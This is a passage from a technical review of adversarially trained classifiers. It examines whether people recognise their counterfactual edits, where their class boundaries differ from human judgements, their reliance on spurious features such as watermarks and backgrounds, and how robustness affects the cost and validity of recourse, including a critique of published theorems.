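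This criticism applies only partly to the 60% figure. Participants had the same nine buttons for the standard network's edits and for the blended photographs, so the buttons alone did not produce the effect. But some of the 60% may be guesses from colour or texture, and people probably actually saw the target animal in fewer than 60% of trials.

Forced choices can also reveal effects too weak to change what people think an image shows. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used ordinary image networks to make two edited versions of the same photograph. For example, they might push one version of an omelette picture towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants viewed both versions side by side for as long as they wanted and chose which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more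 like a truck.

When no pixel value changed by more than two brightness steps, 389 participants chose the version that the networks favoured in 52% of trials, a tiny but statistically reliable effect. A network that had played no part in making the edits made the corresponding choice 85.3% of the time. When participants classified single edited images, they made few errors even at 16 brightness steps. So the noise from ordinary networks carries a trace of the target class that people can pick up, but not enough to make them see the image as that class. This fits the finding that most of this noise consists of features that predict the class.

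A study of teaching provides stronger evidence that people can use the content of robust networks' edits. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used adversarially trained networks to edit photographs towards their true class. They first showed 62 people animal photographs for 17 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among 16 kinds of animal. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on edits with a budget of 20. Three ordinary enhancement methods, which adjust properties such as contrast and lighting, made no significant difference to accuracy even though they changed the images more.

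Talbot and colleagues then taught novices to tell apart four moth species, or four kinds of skin lesion, under made-up Greek names. The names did not describe the classes, so participants had to learn each class from the images and from feedback on their answers. One group saw edited images at the start of training. The edit budget began at 8, halved after each block of 16 trials, and ended at zero. The final test used only new, unedited images.

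| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 47% | 38% |
| Edited, with edits fading out | 58% | 45% |
| Edited, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |

Guessing would give 25% in both tasks. Colour cues that existed only in the edits would not have helped on unedited test images, so the edits must have drawn attention to features that the real classes have. For example, in one moth species the edits enlarged the distinctive spot on each wing. The order of the images also mattered, since for skin lesions the shuffled version was not significantly better than no edits.

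This result may not hold for counterfactuals. The edits strengthened a class already in the photograph, which is easier than introducing a new one. With large budgets, they also tended to turn every benign mole into the same smooth, uniform blob. Real benign moles are smoother than melanomas, but they vary much more than the moles in the edited images.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

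In all these experiments, the network determined the direction of the edit and people judged the result. This shows whether people recognise the features the network associates with a class, but not whether they would place the boundary between two classes where the network does. Testing that requires images on which a classifier and people might disagree, which are hard to find among ordinary photographs because good classifiers label most of them correctly.

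Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, solved this problem by setting classifiers against each other. A controversial stimulus is an image that one classifier confidently assigns to one class and another classifier confidently assigns to a different class. For classifiers $A$ and $B$ and classes $a$ and $b$, they scored an image $x$ by

$$c(x)=\min\bigl\{\hat p_A(a\mid x),\;1-\hat p_A(b\mid x),\;\hat p_B(b\mid x),\;1-\hat p_B(a\mid x)\bigr\}.$$

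The score is high only if $A$ detects $a$ but not $b$ in the image, while $B$ detects $b$ but not $a$. Each image started as random noise, and its pixels were changed to raise this score. People who then judge the image can't agree with both classifiers.

In the main experiment, 60 people judged images made with seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each person saw 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary test photographs, and rated how likely it was that each of the ten classes was present. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so a person could rate several classes highly, or none. The table shows the average correlation between a classifier's outputs and individual people's ratings for five of the seven classifiers.

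| Classifier | Controversial images | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, first trained on ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Standard, trained on CIFAR-10 only | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial training | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| JEM | 0.35 | 0.83 |

The adversarially trained classifiers matched people's judgements about twice as well as the standard ones on controversial images, but less well on ordinary photographs. JEM, the energy-based classifier, did about as well as the adversarially trained ones on controversial images and significantly better on photographs. Its edits were noisy in Augustin and colleagues' comparison, so a classifier can predict people's judgements fairly well without producing clean edits. No classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as the other participants' average ratings did.

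An earlier experiment with 30 people and handwritten digits gave a less favourable result for $\ell_\infty$ training. On controversial images, the correlation with people's judgements was 0.43 for a standard network, 0.46 for an $\ell_\infty$-trained one and 0.57 for an $\ell_2$-trained one. A generative classifier, which learns what each digit looks like, had the highest correlation, at 0.67.

These averages cover many different pairings of classifiers. Reznik, Golan and colleagues report that people tended to agree with the robust classifier when it was paired with a standard one, but often could not recognise anything in the image when both classifiers were robust.

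The first half of this pattern is weaker evidence of agreement with people than it may seem. An image on which a standard and a robust classifier disagree has to produce the intended class in each, but faint noise is enough for the standard one. The robust classifier needs large changes, so it probably determines nearly everything that a person can see in the image. People will then agree with it whenever they can recognise its features, wherever its class boundary lies. Two robust classifiers both need large changes, so images on which they disagree are a better test of the boundary. But an image that nobody can recognise doesn't show on which side of the boundary people would place it.

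### Four robust classifiers and 60 people

Reznik and colleagues therefore looked for controversial images that people could still classify. They searched over inputs to the image generator BigGAN instead of over pixels. For each image, they gave two robust ImageNet classifiers different target classes, such as "lion" for one and "golden retriever" for the other. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly proposed generator inputs, kept those whose images brought both classifiers closer to their targets, and varied them. The resulting images do not always look natural, but they all contain something like an object.

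The four classifiers were a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L, a ViT-B and a Swin-L, all trained at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255. They form six pairs, and with eight classes there are 56 ways to assign two different targets to a pair. The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each assignment in each pair, 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so each image received ten judgements. Participants saw the two target labels without knowing where they came from, chose one, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

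On images designed to make each classifier disagree with another, the classifiers' agreement with people was near chance: 51.3% for the ResNet-101, 50.8% for the ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for the Swin-L and 48.6% for the ViT-B. The majority choice of the nine other people who saw the same image matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. People mostly saw the same thing, so confusing images can't explain the classifiers' low scores.

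It is tempting to conclude that robust classifiers are no better than a coin toss at predicting what people see, but the design of the test fixes their average. The two classifiers in a pair disagree on every image, and a person has only their two answers to choose from. Each choice therefore matches exactly one of them. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of choices that match classifier $i$ on the images that split it from classifier $j$, then

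$$a_{ij}+a_{ji}=100\%.$$

Every pair of classifiers averages 50%, and so do all four together, which matches the published figures. Two classifiers that agreed with people on all but one image in a thousand would also average 50%, because the test would include only images on which one of them was wrong.

The individual scores could still vary, however. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one of the classifiers, with as much random variation as real people show, and that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The near-equal scores in the real experiment therefore show that none of the four classifiers comes close to matching people, and that none is clearly better than the others. They don't show how far robust classifiers in general are from matching people. Every classifier also scored near 50% on only the images on which all ten people agreed, and on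 only the choices that people were certain about, but the same arithmetic applies to those subsets.

A more informative result comes from 17 other robust ImageNet classifiers, which were not used to make or select the images. The selection did not force them to disagree with each other, so their average agreement with people could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. It was 67.3%, with individual classifiers ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two people who judged the same image agreed 81.3% of the time, 14 percentage points more often, so these classifiers differ from people more than people differ from each other. On a scale where chance is 0 and agreement between people is 1, the average robust classifier scores about 0.55.

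Even this figure depends on the choice of images. The search was for pictures on which robust classifiers disagree, and these are presumably difficult for other robust classifiers too, so agreement on ordinary photographs should be higher. Reznik and colleagues tested no standard classifiers, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training brought the boundaries closer to people's or further away.

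The images also differ from counterfactual explanations because they came from a generator, with no original photograph and no limit on the size of a change, so participants were not judging edits. All four classifiers that shaped the images had $\ell_\infty$ training, which gave weaker edits in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments. The results show which images people and these classifiers disagree about, but not how often editing a dog photograph towards "cat" would produce such an image.

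### Recognisable features, different boundaries

Gaziv and colleagues found that robust networks can steer what people see, while Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks often classify images differently from people. These findings can both be true, because a long edit towards "cat" keeps adding features that the network associates with cats, and if people share enough of those associations, they will eventually see a cat too. As long as the network's typical cat looks like a cat, this can happen even if the network and people switch from "dog" to "cat" at different points, or disagree about images far from any such path of edits.

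More robust classifiers do not reliably agree more with people. Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy under attack and agreement with people among the 17 additional classifiers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from noise and changed it until a network's internal activations at a chosen layer matched those for a real photograph. The network then treats the two images alike from that layer onwards, and the researchers tested whether people recognise the same object in both.

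In experiments with about 20 people each and 16 possible answers, participants recognised images matched at the last layers of standard networks at close to chance rates. They recognised images from adversarially trained networks clearly more often, though still less often than photographs. The limited set of answers inflated the scores. Training on random noise of the same size did not help. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the images were (the correlation was 0.31). Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes the images more recognisable.

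For counterfactuals, it matters most whether the network's label or the person's changes first as the edit grows. Gaziv and colleagues' disruption experiment gives a rough answer, because they measured both at a range of budgets. People needed edits about twice as large to lose the original category as often as a second network trained in the same way at radius 3. If this also holds for edits towards a chosen class, a search that stops as soon as a robust classifier switches to "cat" will often return a picture that people still call a dog. They may notice a change in the ears and correctly infer that it moves the classifier towards "cat", but they would need a larger edit to see a cat.

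## Real class differences that robust classifiers ignore, and spurious ones they use

In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, edits that followed a network's own gradient changed a robust network's label well before people stopped seeing the original animal. Other edits change what people see before they change the label. For example, altering 20 pixels can make people read a handwritten 3 as a 5 while a robust classifier still outputs "3". So an edit made of recognisable features can mislead people about the class in two ways. It can omit a real difference because the classifier ignores it, or include an unrelated feature because the classifier uses it.

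### When the training radius reaches another class

Adversarial training assumes that no allowed change alters the true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, ask what happens when this assumption fails. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the true class of image $x$, and let $\bot$ stand for images that belong to no class. The smallest change that produces a different recognisable class has size

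$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\|:\mathcal{O}(x+\delta)\notin\{\mathcal{O}(x),\bot\}\}.$$

If the training radius is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ and training succeeds, the classifier gives the old label to an image that now belongs to another class. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance.

A smaller radius doesn't solve the problem. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by an $\ell_2$ distance of 19, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that is stable at a radius above 19 must label the pineapple a goldfinch, and one trained at a smaller radius may still change its prediction under noise of length 19. Avoiding both errors would require a distance measure under which images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes. With such a measure, every image could be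 classified correctly by finding its nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as the original classification task.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) illustrates excessive invariance with points on two spheres, where the class depends on the radius. A classifier can be optimal on a finite sample and still give the same output when changing a single coordinate moves a point from one sphere to the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and Papernot, 2019) argues that training for norm-bounded robustness makes this fault worse.

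### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which classifiers were robust at large radii. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

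At least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones. Both kinds of edit had an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The automatic method is therefore a poor source of labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) had this problem when they tried to train on such images in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, and used human labels instead.

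For only the images that people relabelled, the table shows how often each classifier agreed with the new label. The $\ell_0$ edits limit the number of changed pixels, typically to about 25.

| Classifier | $\ell_0$ edits | $\ell_\infty$ edits, 0.3 | $\ell_\infty$ edits, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, radius 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial training, radius 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

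If training at radius 0.3 succeeds, the result must be 0%, because every image in that column lies within 0.3 of a digit with the old label. For another classifier, a mathematical proof guarantees correct answers on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. That classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the manual edits. The proof is valid, but it counts the old label as correct even where people see a new digit.

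These radii are much larger than those commonly used for photographs. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit classifiers trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the standard classifier on the relabelled images. So a classifier can become less sensitive to real class differences even when the training radius is too small to reach another class.

A counterfactual search that starts from a 3 may pass an image that people already read as a 5 and keep going, because the classifier still outputs "3". The finished edit will be readable, but it will exaggerate how much has to change to make a 5.

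### A visible edit to the wrong feature

Tramèr and colleagues use a model to explain how such a classifier can do well on a test set. In the model, a small feature, $x_1=\pm0.5$, defines the class. A larger feature, $x_2=\pm1$, is almost unrelated to the class in the real world, but agrees with it about 95% of the time in a curated dataset. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ has about 95% accuracy on that dataset, even under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.99.

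For a typical positive example, this classifier's counterfactual moves $x_2$ from 1 to just below 0 and leaves $x_1$ alone. This edit is large and easy to see, but it does not change the true class. Moving $x_1$ from 0.5 to just below 0 is half as large an edit and would change the true class, but the classifier's prediction would stay the same. In the earlier example from Tsipras and colleagues, the robust edit was right only on the assumption that the strong feature defined the class. Here the strong feature is only correlated with the class, so the same classifier ignores a real difference and uses a spurious one.

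In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is one such spurious feature. It helps to identify an 8 even after $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.4, but a thicker pen would raise it for any digit. Randomly rotating and shifting the digits during training made robust classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than the standard classifier did.

### Counterfactuals made without a classifier

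For photographs, the most direct evidence of excessive invariance comes from Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*. They used a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, to make counterfactuals without consulting any classifier. Each step follows roughly the direction

$$\nabla\log p(x'\mid t)+w\bigl[\nabla\log p(x'\mid t)-\nabla\log p(x')\bigr]+\nabla\log q(x'\mid x).$$

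The first term makes the image more typical of the target class $t$. The bracket, with weight $w=15$, strengthens whatever distinguishes that class from other images. The last term keeps the changes small and sparse, because $q$ is a distribution with a sharp peak at the original image $x$.

Yeats and colleagues took 10,000 training images from each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house-number photographs) and made two counterfactuals per image for each of the ten classes. A tenth of the resulting 200,000 images per dataset had the original class as the intended class. Standard classifiers assigned most of the counterfactuals to the intended class. Robust classifiers did very poorly when the intended class differed from the original, and those trained with a larger radius kept the original label more often. The count of kept labels included only originals that the robust classifier had labelled correctly,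 so it does not simply reflect errors on the originals.

As the radius grew, the robust classifiers were also more likely to misclassify an unedited training image if its counterfactuals were close, and their confidence became correlated with the distance to those counterfactuals ($r^2=0.39$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on SVHN).

Low contrast can bring two classes close together. Suppose changing a 3 into an 8 means repainting 40 pixels, or 120 colour values. If the digit differs from its background by 0.5 per value, the edit has an $\ell_2$ length of 5.5. If the difference is only 0.1, the length is 1.1, although people may still read both digits easily. A classifier whose prediction stays the same under every change of length 1.1 cannot classify the fainter digit correctly both before and after the edit.

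On SVHN, adversarial training collapsed at radii of 0.5 and above. Yeats and colleagues suspect this is connected to the fact that many of the SVHN counterfactuals were about 1 away from their originals. If two images of different classes are 1 apart, their midpoint is within 0.5 of both, so a classifier that is stable at that radius around both images would have to give the midpoint two different labels. Their hypothesis is plausible, but they did not test it, and their training settings may also have contributed to the collapse.

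Yeats and colleagues also ran the diffusion method on images that a robust classifier had already edited. These images needed larger changes to reach another class than ordinary training images did, so robust edits tend to move an image well away from other classes. This is consistent with the idea that the search for a robust edit passes the first real example of a class and ends at an exaggerated one.

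The study is limited to one classifier architecture, one type of diffusion model, one attack, $\ell_2$ changes and two datasets of small images. More seriously, Yeats and colleagues used standard classifiers to judge the quality of the counterfactuals. Standard classifiers respond to faint patterns that people cannot see, and a diffusion model trained on the same images might reproduce those patterns. A standard classifier could then label an unchanged dog as a cat because of a trace of "cat" noise, and a robust classifier that still labeled it a dog would be right. Yeats and colleagues acknowledge that some SVHN counterfactuals fail.

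They conclude that non-robust features and meaningful ones overlap considerably. The digit experiments support this more firmly because people supplied the labels. For photographs, the correlation with confidence on unedited images is suggestive, but people would need to judge the counterfactuals to establish how often the robust classifiers were wrong.

### Why backgrounds can survive an attack

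A classifier that can't use small differences has to find larger ones, and these need not belong to the object. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, study this with a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from core features, which determine it, and spurious features, which only correlate with them. For weights $\theta$ and an $\ell_p$ attack of size $\epsilon$, the worst squared error is

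$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\bigl(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\bigr)^2=\bigl(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\bigr)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The attack therefore adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ to the size of the error. Suppose a model gives weight 1 to a single core feature, and the data also contain three spurious features that nearly copy it. Putting weight 1/4 on each of the four features gives almost the same prediction. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, this reduces the added error from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/2$, because the attacker has to divide a perturbation of the same total size among four features. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the added error stays at $\epsilon$, because the attacker can change every feature by the full $\epsilon$. But if a spurious feature varies three times as much as the core one, a weight of 1/3 on it alone gives almost the same prediction,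 and the added error falls to $\epsilon/3$ even under an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

In this model, $\ell_2$ training thus increases reliance on spurious features in general, while $\ell_\infty$ training does so only when those features are large. Moayeri and colleagues tested whether this holds for images by comparing 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained with each norm, with standard ones. ImageNet-9 places objects on new backgrounds taken either from their own class or from random classes, and the difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network relies on the background. This difference was larger than in the standard networks for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by a relative 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 5, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

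Waterbirds, a set of composite images, gave a similar result. In 95% of its training images, land birds appear over land and water birds over water. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer on these images. Reversing the backgrounds then hurt performance more in all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks than in the standard ones.

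The robust networks' lower accuracy could explain part of the effect. A network that recognises fewer objects may depend more on the surroundings, and *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work in which more accurate models relied less on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues address this with two other tests. Blur and noise, which damage the object and background alike, reduced accuracy by about the same proportion for robust and standard networks. Photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions reduced it proportionally more for the robust ones. Lower accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although those photographs also change the viewpoint. In some larger ResNets, however, $\ell_\infty$ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the theory does not explain.

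In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their class and trained standard networks on them. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the higher the networks' accuracy under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The tint adds 0.25 to one colour channel of every pixel, an $\ell_2$ change of up to 8, so a small attack can't remove it. Many backgrounds are similarly hard to remove because they cover more of the picture than the object does. This is awkward for counterfactuals, because the most recognisable edits have mostly come from $\ell_2$-trained networks, whose reliance on backgrounds grew most.

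### Watermarks, cages and graffiti

Counterfactual edits can reveal spurious features. When Boreiko and colleagues used their robust ImageNet network to turn other objects into Granny Smith apples, the edits repeatedly added marks resembling text. The network classified one bell pepper edited this way as a Granny Smith with 94% confidence. Of the 1,300 training photographs of these apples, 90 had watermarks, 53 of them from the same picture agency, and almost none contained other text. Pasting an imitation of that agency's watermark onto the original pepper was enough to make the network label it "Granny Smith".

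They then pasted the watermark onto the test images. The share of "Granny Smith" answers that were correct fell from 61.1% to 43.8% for the robust network and from 90.3% to 53.2% for a standard ResNet-50, so the watermark pushes both networks towards this class. But the reported percentages fit a test set with 30 Granny Smith images among 30,000 photographs. If that is the right size, the watermark produced only 13 additional false "Granny Smith" answers from the robust network and 19 from the standard one, so it is rarely enough by itself to change the answer.

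Other edits exposed cues in the same way. Editing an image of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but editing it towards "white shark" produced only a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks include parts of the diver's protective cage. Edits towards "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up to the camera, sometimes contained human fingers or faces.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes more systematically for spurious features. They split each class score of a robust network into components and, for the most promising ones, changed a grey image to make the component as large as possible. One person inspected these images alongside the training photographs that most activated the component, and a second person checked the findings. They found 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

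Neuhaus and colleagues count a feature as harmful if it triggers a class when the object is absent. They found real photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and plants without koalas that the robust network and three standard ones all assigned to the missing object's class. Because all four networks made these errors, the harmful features come mainly from the training data. The researchers also made counterfactuals in which graffiti alone changed the label to "freight car", with no part of a freight car visible. Their search explicitly rewarded the graffiti component, so these edits confirm a cue they already knew about.

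For 100 of the features, they measured how well a network's class probability separates real members of the class from photographs that show only the spurious feature. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630 and a standard one scored 0.851. The comparison is unfair to the robust network because its components ranked the candidate photographs. But a second robust ResNet-50, which had no part in the selection, scored only 0.651, so the selection probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Both robust networks were also far less accurate than the standard one, at about 57% compared with 81%, which leaves the same doubt as in Moayeri and colleagues' experiments.

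### What a recognisable edit describes

Boreiko and colleagues regard cages and watermarks as faults of the classifier, not of the explanation, and for a developer this is the right view. The grid on the coral reef correctly shows that the network associates cages with white sharks, and it led the researchers to the cause in the training set without any test photographs of sharks. A method that always produced a convincing shark would have hidden this association.

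But the same edit fails someone who wants to know how a white shark differs from a tiger shark, because it suggests looking for a cage. Most people would notice that mistake because they already know what sharks look like, but they might not notice a similar one with moths or skin lesions. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. If an edit towards "pneumonia" changed marks specific to one hospital, a patient couldn't tell that those marks were not signs of disease.

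Calling a robust classifier's edits "more meaningful" is therefore justified if the phrase means that people can recognise what changed and that the change raised the classifier's confidence. It doesn't follow that the new features belong to the class, or that each of them contributed to the result. Boreiko and colleagues had to paste in the watermark separately to find out what effect it had by itself.

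A feature missing from the edits may still be important to the class. A counterfactual search changes features that affect the classifier's output, so it can expose a spurious feature, but nothing leads it to add a real one that the classifier ignores. Someone could study thousands of edits from an overly invariant digit classifier without learning that it ignores the few strokes that turn a 3 into a 5. To find this out, they would have to draw the strokes themselves and see that the predicted label stays the same.

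## Validity and the size of the change needed

A rejected loan applicant can use a counterfactual explanation only if the change it describes would reverse the decision and is achievable. Researchers use the term recourse for advice on how people can change their own features to obtain a favourable outcome. Validity measures whether the change reverses the decision, and cost measures how large the change is. One might expect adversarial training to worsen both, since it trains a classifier to give the same output when the input changes.

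### What a validity score measures

Suppose a search returns the counterfactual $x'_i$ for person $i$, and $t$ is the target class. Over $n$ people, validity is

$$V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[f(x'_i)=t\bigr],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the classifier assigns the counterfactual to $t$ and 0 otherwise. An exact search would score 100% whenever a counterfactual exists, because reaching the target class is part of the definition. But most practical methods are heuristics, as *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes. A score below 100% can therefore mean that no counterfactual exists within the allowed changes, or only that the search missed it.

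Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) show in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* how much the search method affects whether recourse is found. They trained ordinary neural networks on four datasets and looked for recourse for the people each network rejected. The search could change only one or two features, each by at most 0.75 standard deviations. The table shows how often three search methods succeeded: gradient descent, a single step that treats the loss as linear, and an exact solution for a simple linear model fitted to the network near each person.

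| Data | Gradient descent | Single linear step | Fitted linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 21.0% | 0.7% | 22.0% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 57.9% | 0.0% | 15.6% |
| Bail | 31.7% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| German Credit | 80.4% | 12.7% | 20.4% |

Each row uses the same networks. Someone who used only the single step would conclude that the Compas network offers no recourse, although gradient descent found recourse for more than half of the people the network rejected.

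The score also depends on who is counted. For Compas, it rises from 57.9% to 88.3% if people whom the network already accepts count as successes.

Validity also depends on the search settings. A larger edit budget cannot lower validity in an exact search, because every edit allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed. A higher confidence threshold makes validity harder to achieve, since an edit that reaches 60% probability of the target class is valid at a threshold of 50% but not at 95%. The number and size of the steps determine how far the search gets. Altmeyer and colleagues kept both fixed when they found 68% validity on Adult for their more robust models, against 99% for ordinary ones. They note that longer searches would raise the figure.

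### Cost and validity at larger training radii

*On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) is the main study of robust classifiers and recourse. The researchers used three datasets: German Credit, with 1,000 credit applicants labelled as good or bad risks; Adult, with 48,842 people labelled by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year; and COMPAS, with 18,876 defendants released on bail. On each dataset, they trained logistic regression models and small neural networks at radii of 0 (ordinary training), 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.3.

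They then searched for recourse with four methods. SCFE is the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, and C-CHVAE searches through a generative model. Growing Spheres samples random points in a sphere around the person's features, enlarging or shrinking the sphere until it finds a nearby point with the other label. ROAR looks for recourse that would remain valid if the model changed. Cost was the average $\ell_2$ distance between the person's original features and the counterfactual over the test set. Validity was the number of successful counterfactuals divided by the size of the whole test set.

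Recourse always required larger changes to the input for the robust models than for the standard ones, and the difference grew with the training radius on all three datasets. Validity fell as the radius grew, and on average it dropped to zero at radii above 0.2. Making the networks deeper or wider did not change either result on Adult with the radius fixed at 0.3. Krishna and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness and recourse have an inherent trade-off.

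They measured validity "under resource constraints", so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to the limits on the search. When they allowed more iterations, the trend in the size of the change needed stayed similar, but they report no such check for validity. Taken literally, an average validity of zero means that every search failed, yet the paper compares the sizes of the changes for models trained at 0.3. Those sizes come either from edits that did not work or from a search with looser limits.

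### The theorems

Krishna and colleagues also give five theorems, three on cost and two on validity. The first concerns a linear model and the gradient search. Let $w_N$ and $w_R$ be the weights of the standard and robust models, and $\zeta_N$ and $\zeta_R$ the edits for the same person. Then

$$\|\zeta_N\|_2-\|\zeta_R\|_2\;\le\;\left|\lambda\,\frac{2\|w_N\|_2+\Delta}{\|w_N\|_2\,(\|w_N\|_2-\Delta)}\right|,\qquad \Delta=N\eta\bigl(y\|x\|_2+\epsilon\sqrt d\bigr).$$

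Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the distance penalty, $N$ the number of training epochs, $\eta$ the learning rate and $d$ the number of features. $\Delta$ bounds the distance between the two sets of weights when training starts from the same point. The proof requires $\Delta$ to be smaller than $\|w_N\|_2$, which can fail after long training because $\Delta$ grows with every epoch. The proof also omits the gap between the person's score and the target score, which is valid only if that gap is at most 1.

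The left side is the standard model's cost minus the robust model's, so the theorem limits how far the standard model's cost can exceed the robust model's. The full proof, in the 2023 preprint by Krishna and colleagues, gives the same limit in the other direction. If the limit is 3, the robust model's cost may be anywhere from 3 lower to 3 higher than the standard model's. A larger training radius raises $\Delta$ and loosens the limit, so the costs can differ by more but need not. The theorem is therefore compatible with the measured rise in cost but does not predict it.

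The other two theorems about the size of the change have the same form. For very wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their parameters, the limit is $1/a+1/b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two models' gradients at the person's features. For C-CHVAE, the limit is the sum of the distances the two searches covered in the generative model's code space, multiplied by a constant that bounds how much the generator can stretch distances. Neither theorem shows which model's recourse requires the larger change.

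The validity theorem for linear models does name a winner. It states that the standard model gives its own counterfactual $x'_N$ at least as high a probability of the favourable class as the robust model gives to $x'_R$, provided that

$$|f_N(x'_R)-f_N(x'_N)|\le\Delta\,\|x'_R\|_2.$$

This does not follow, because the proof assumes the conclusion and derives the condition from it. At most, it shows that the conclusion implies the condition, and the reverse can fail. For example, if both searches return the same point, the left side is zero and the condition is met, but the robust model could still give that point the higher probability. The theorem for wide networks has the same fault. In the experiments on Adult, the standard model had the higher validity wherever the condition held, which was for more than 90% of the test samples. This is a useful observation about these models, but it isn't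 a general result.

### A linear example

A linear model is simple enough to separate the effect of the search from the effect of the classifier. Suppose an applicant's score is −0.5, the boundary is at 0 and the search aims for a score of 0.5. The gap to close is $m=1$, and an edit becomes valid once it has closed half of it. The search minimises

$$(m-w\cdot z)^2+\lambda\|z\|_2^2$$

over edits $z$. The solution is the edit given earlier for linear models,

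$$z=\frac{m}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

This edit closes a fraction $\|w\|_2^2/(\lambda+\|w\|_2^2)$ of the gap. Adversarial training tends to shrink the weights because the attack reduces the margin more when the weights are large. The table therefore compares a steep model with weight norm 2 and a shallow one with weight norm 0.5.

| Weight norm | $\lambda$ | Length of edit | Share of gap closed | Valid? |
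|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 80% | yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 20% | no |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 98% | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.43 | 71% | yes |

At $\lambda=1$ the two edits are equally long, but only the steep model's is valid. Lowering the penalty to 0.1 makes the shallow model's edit valid too, at about three times the length of the steep model's. So a fall in validity at a fixed penalty may just mean that the search stopped too early.

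A limit on the number of steps has the same effect, even with no penalty. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining gap by $1-0.2\|w\|_2^2$. For the steep model this factor is 0.2, so the first step closes 80% of the gap. For the shallow model it is 0.95, and the edit becomes valid only at the fourteenth step. With a limit of ten steps, validity would be 100% for the steep model and 0% for the shallow one.

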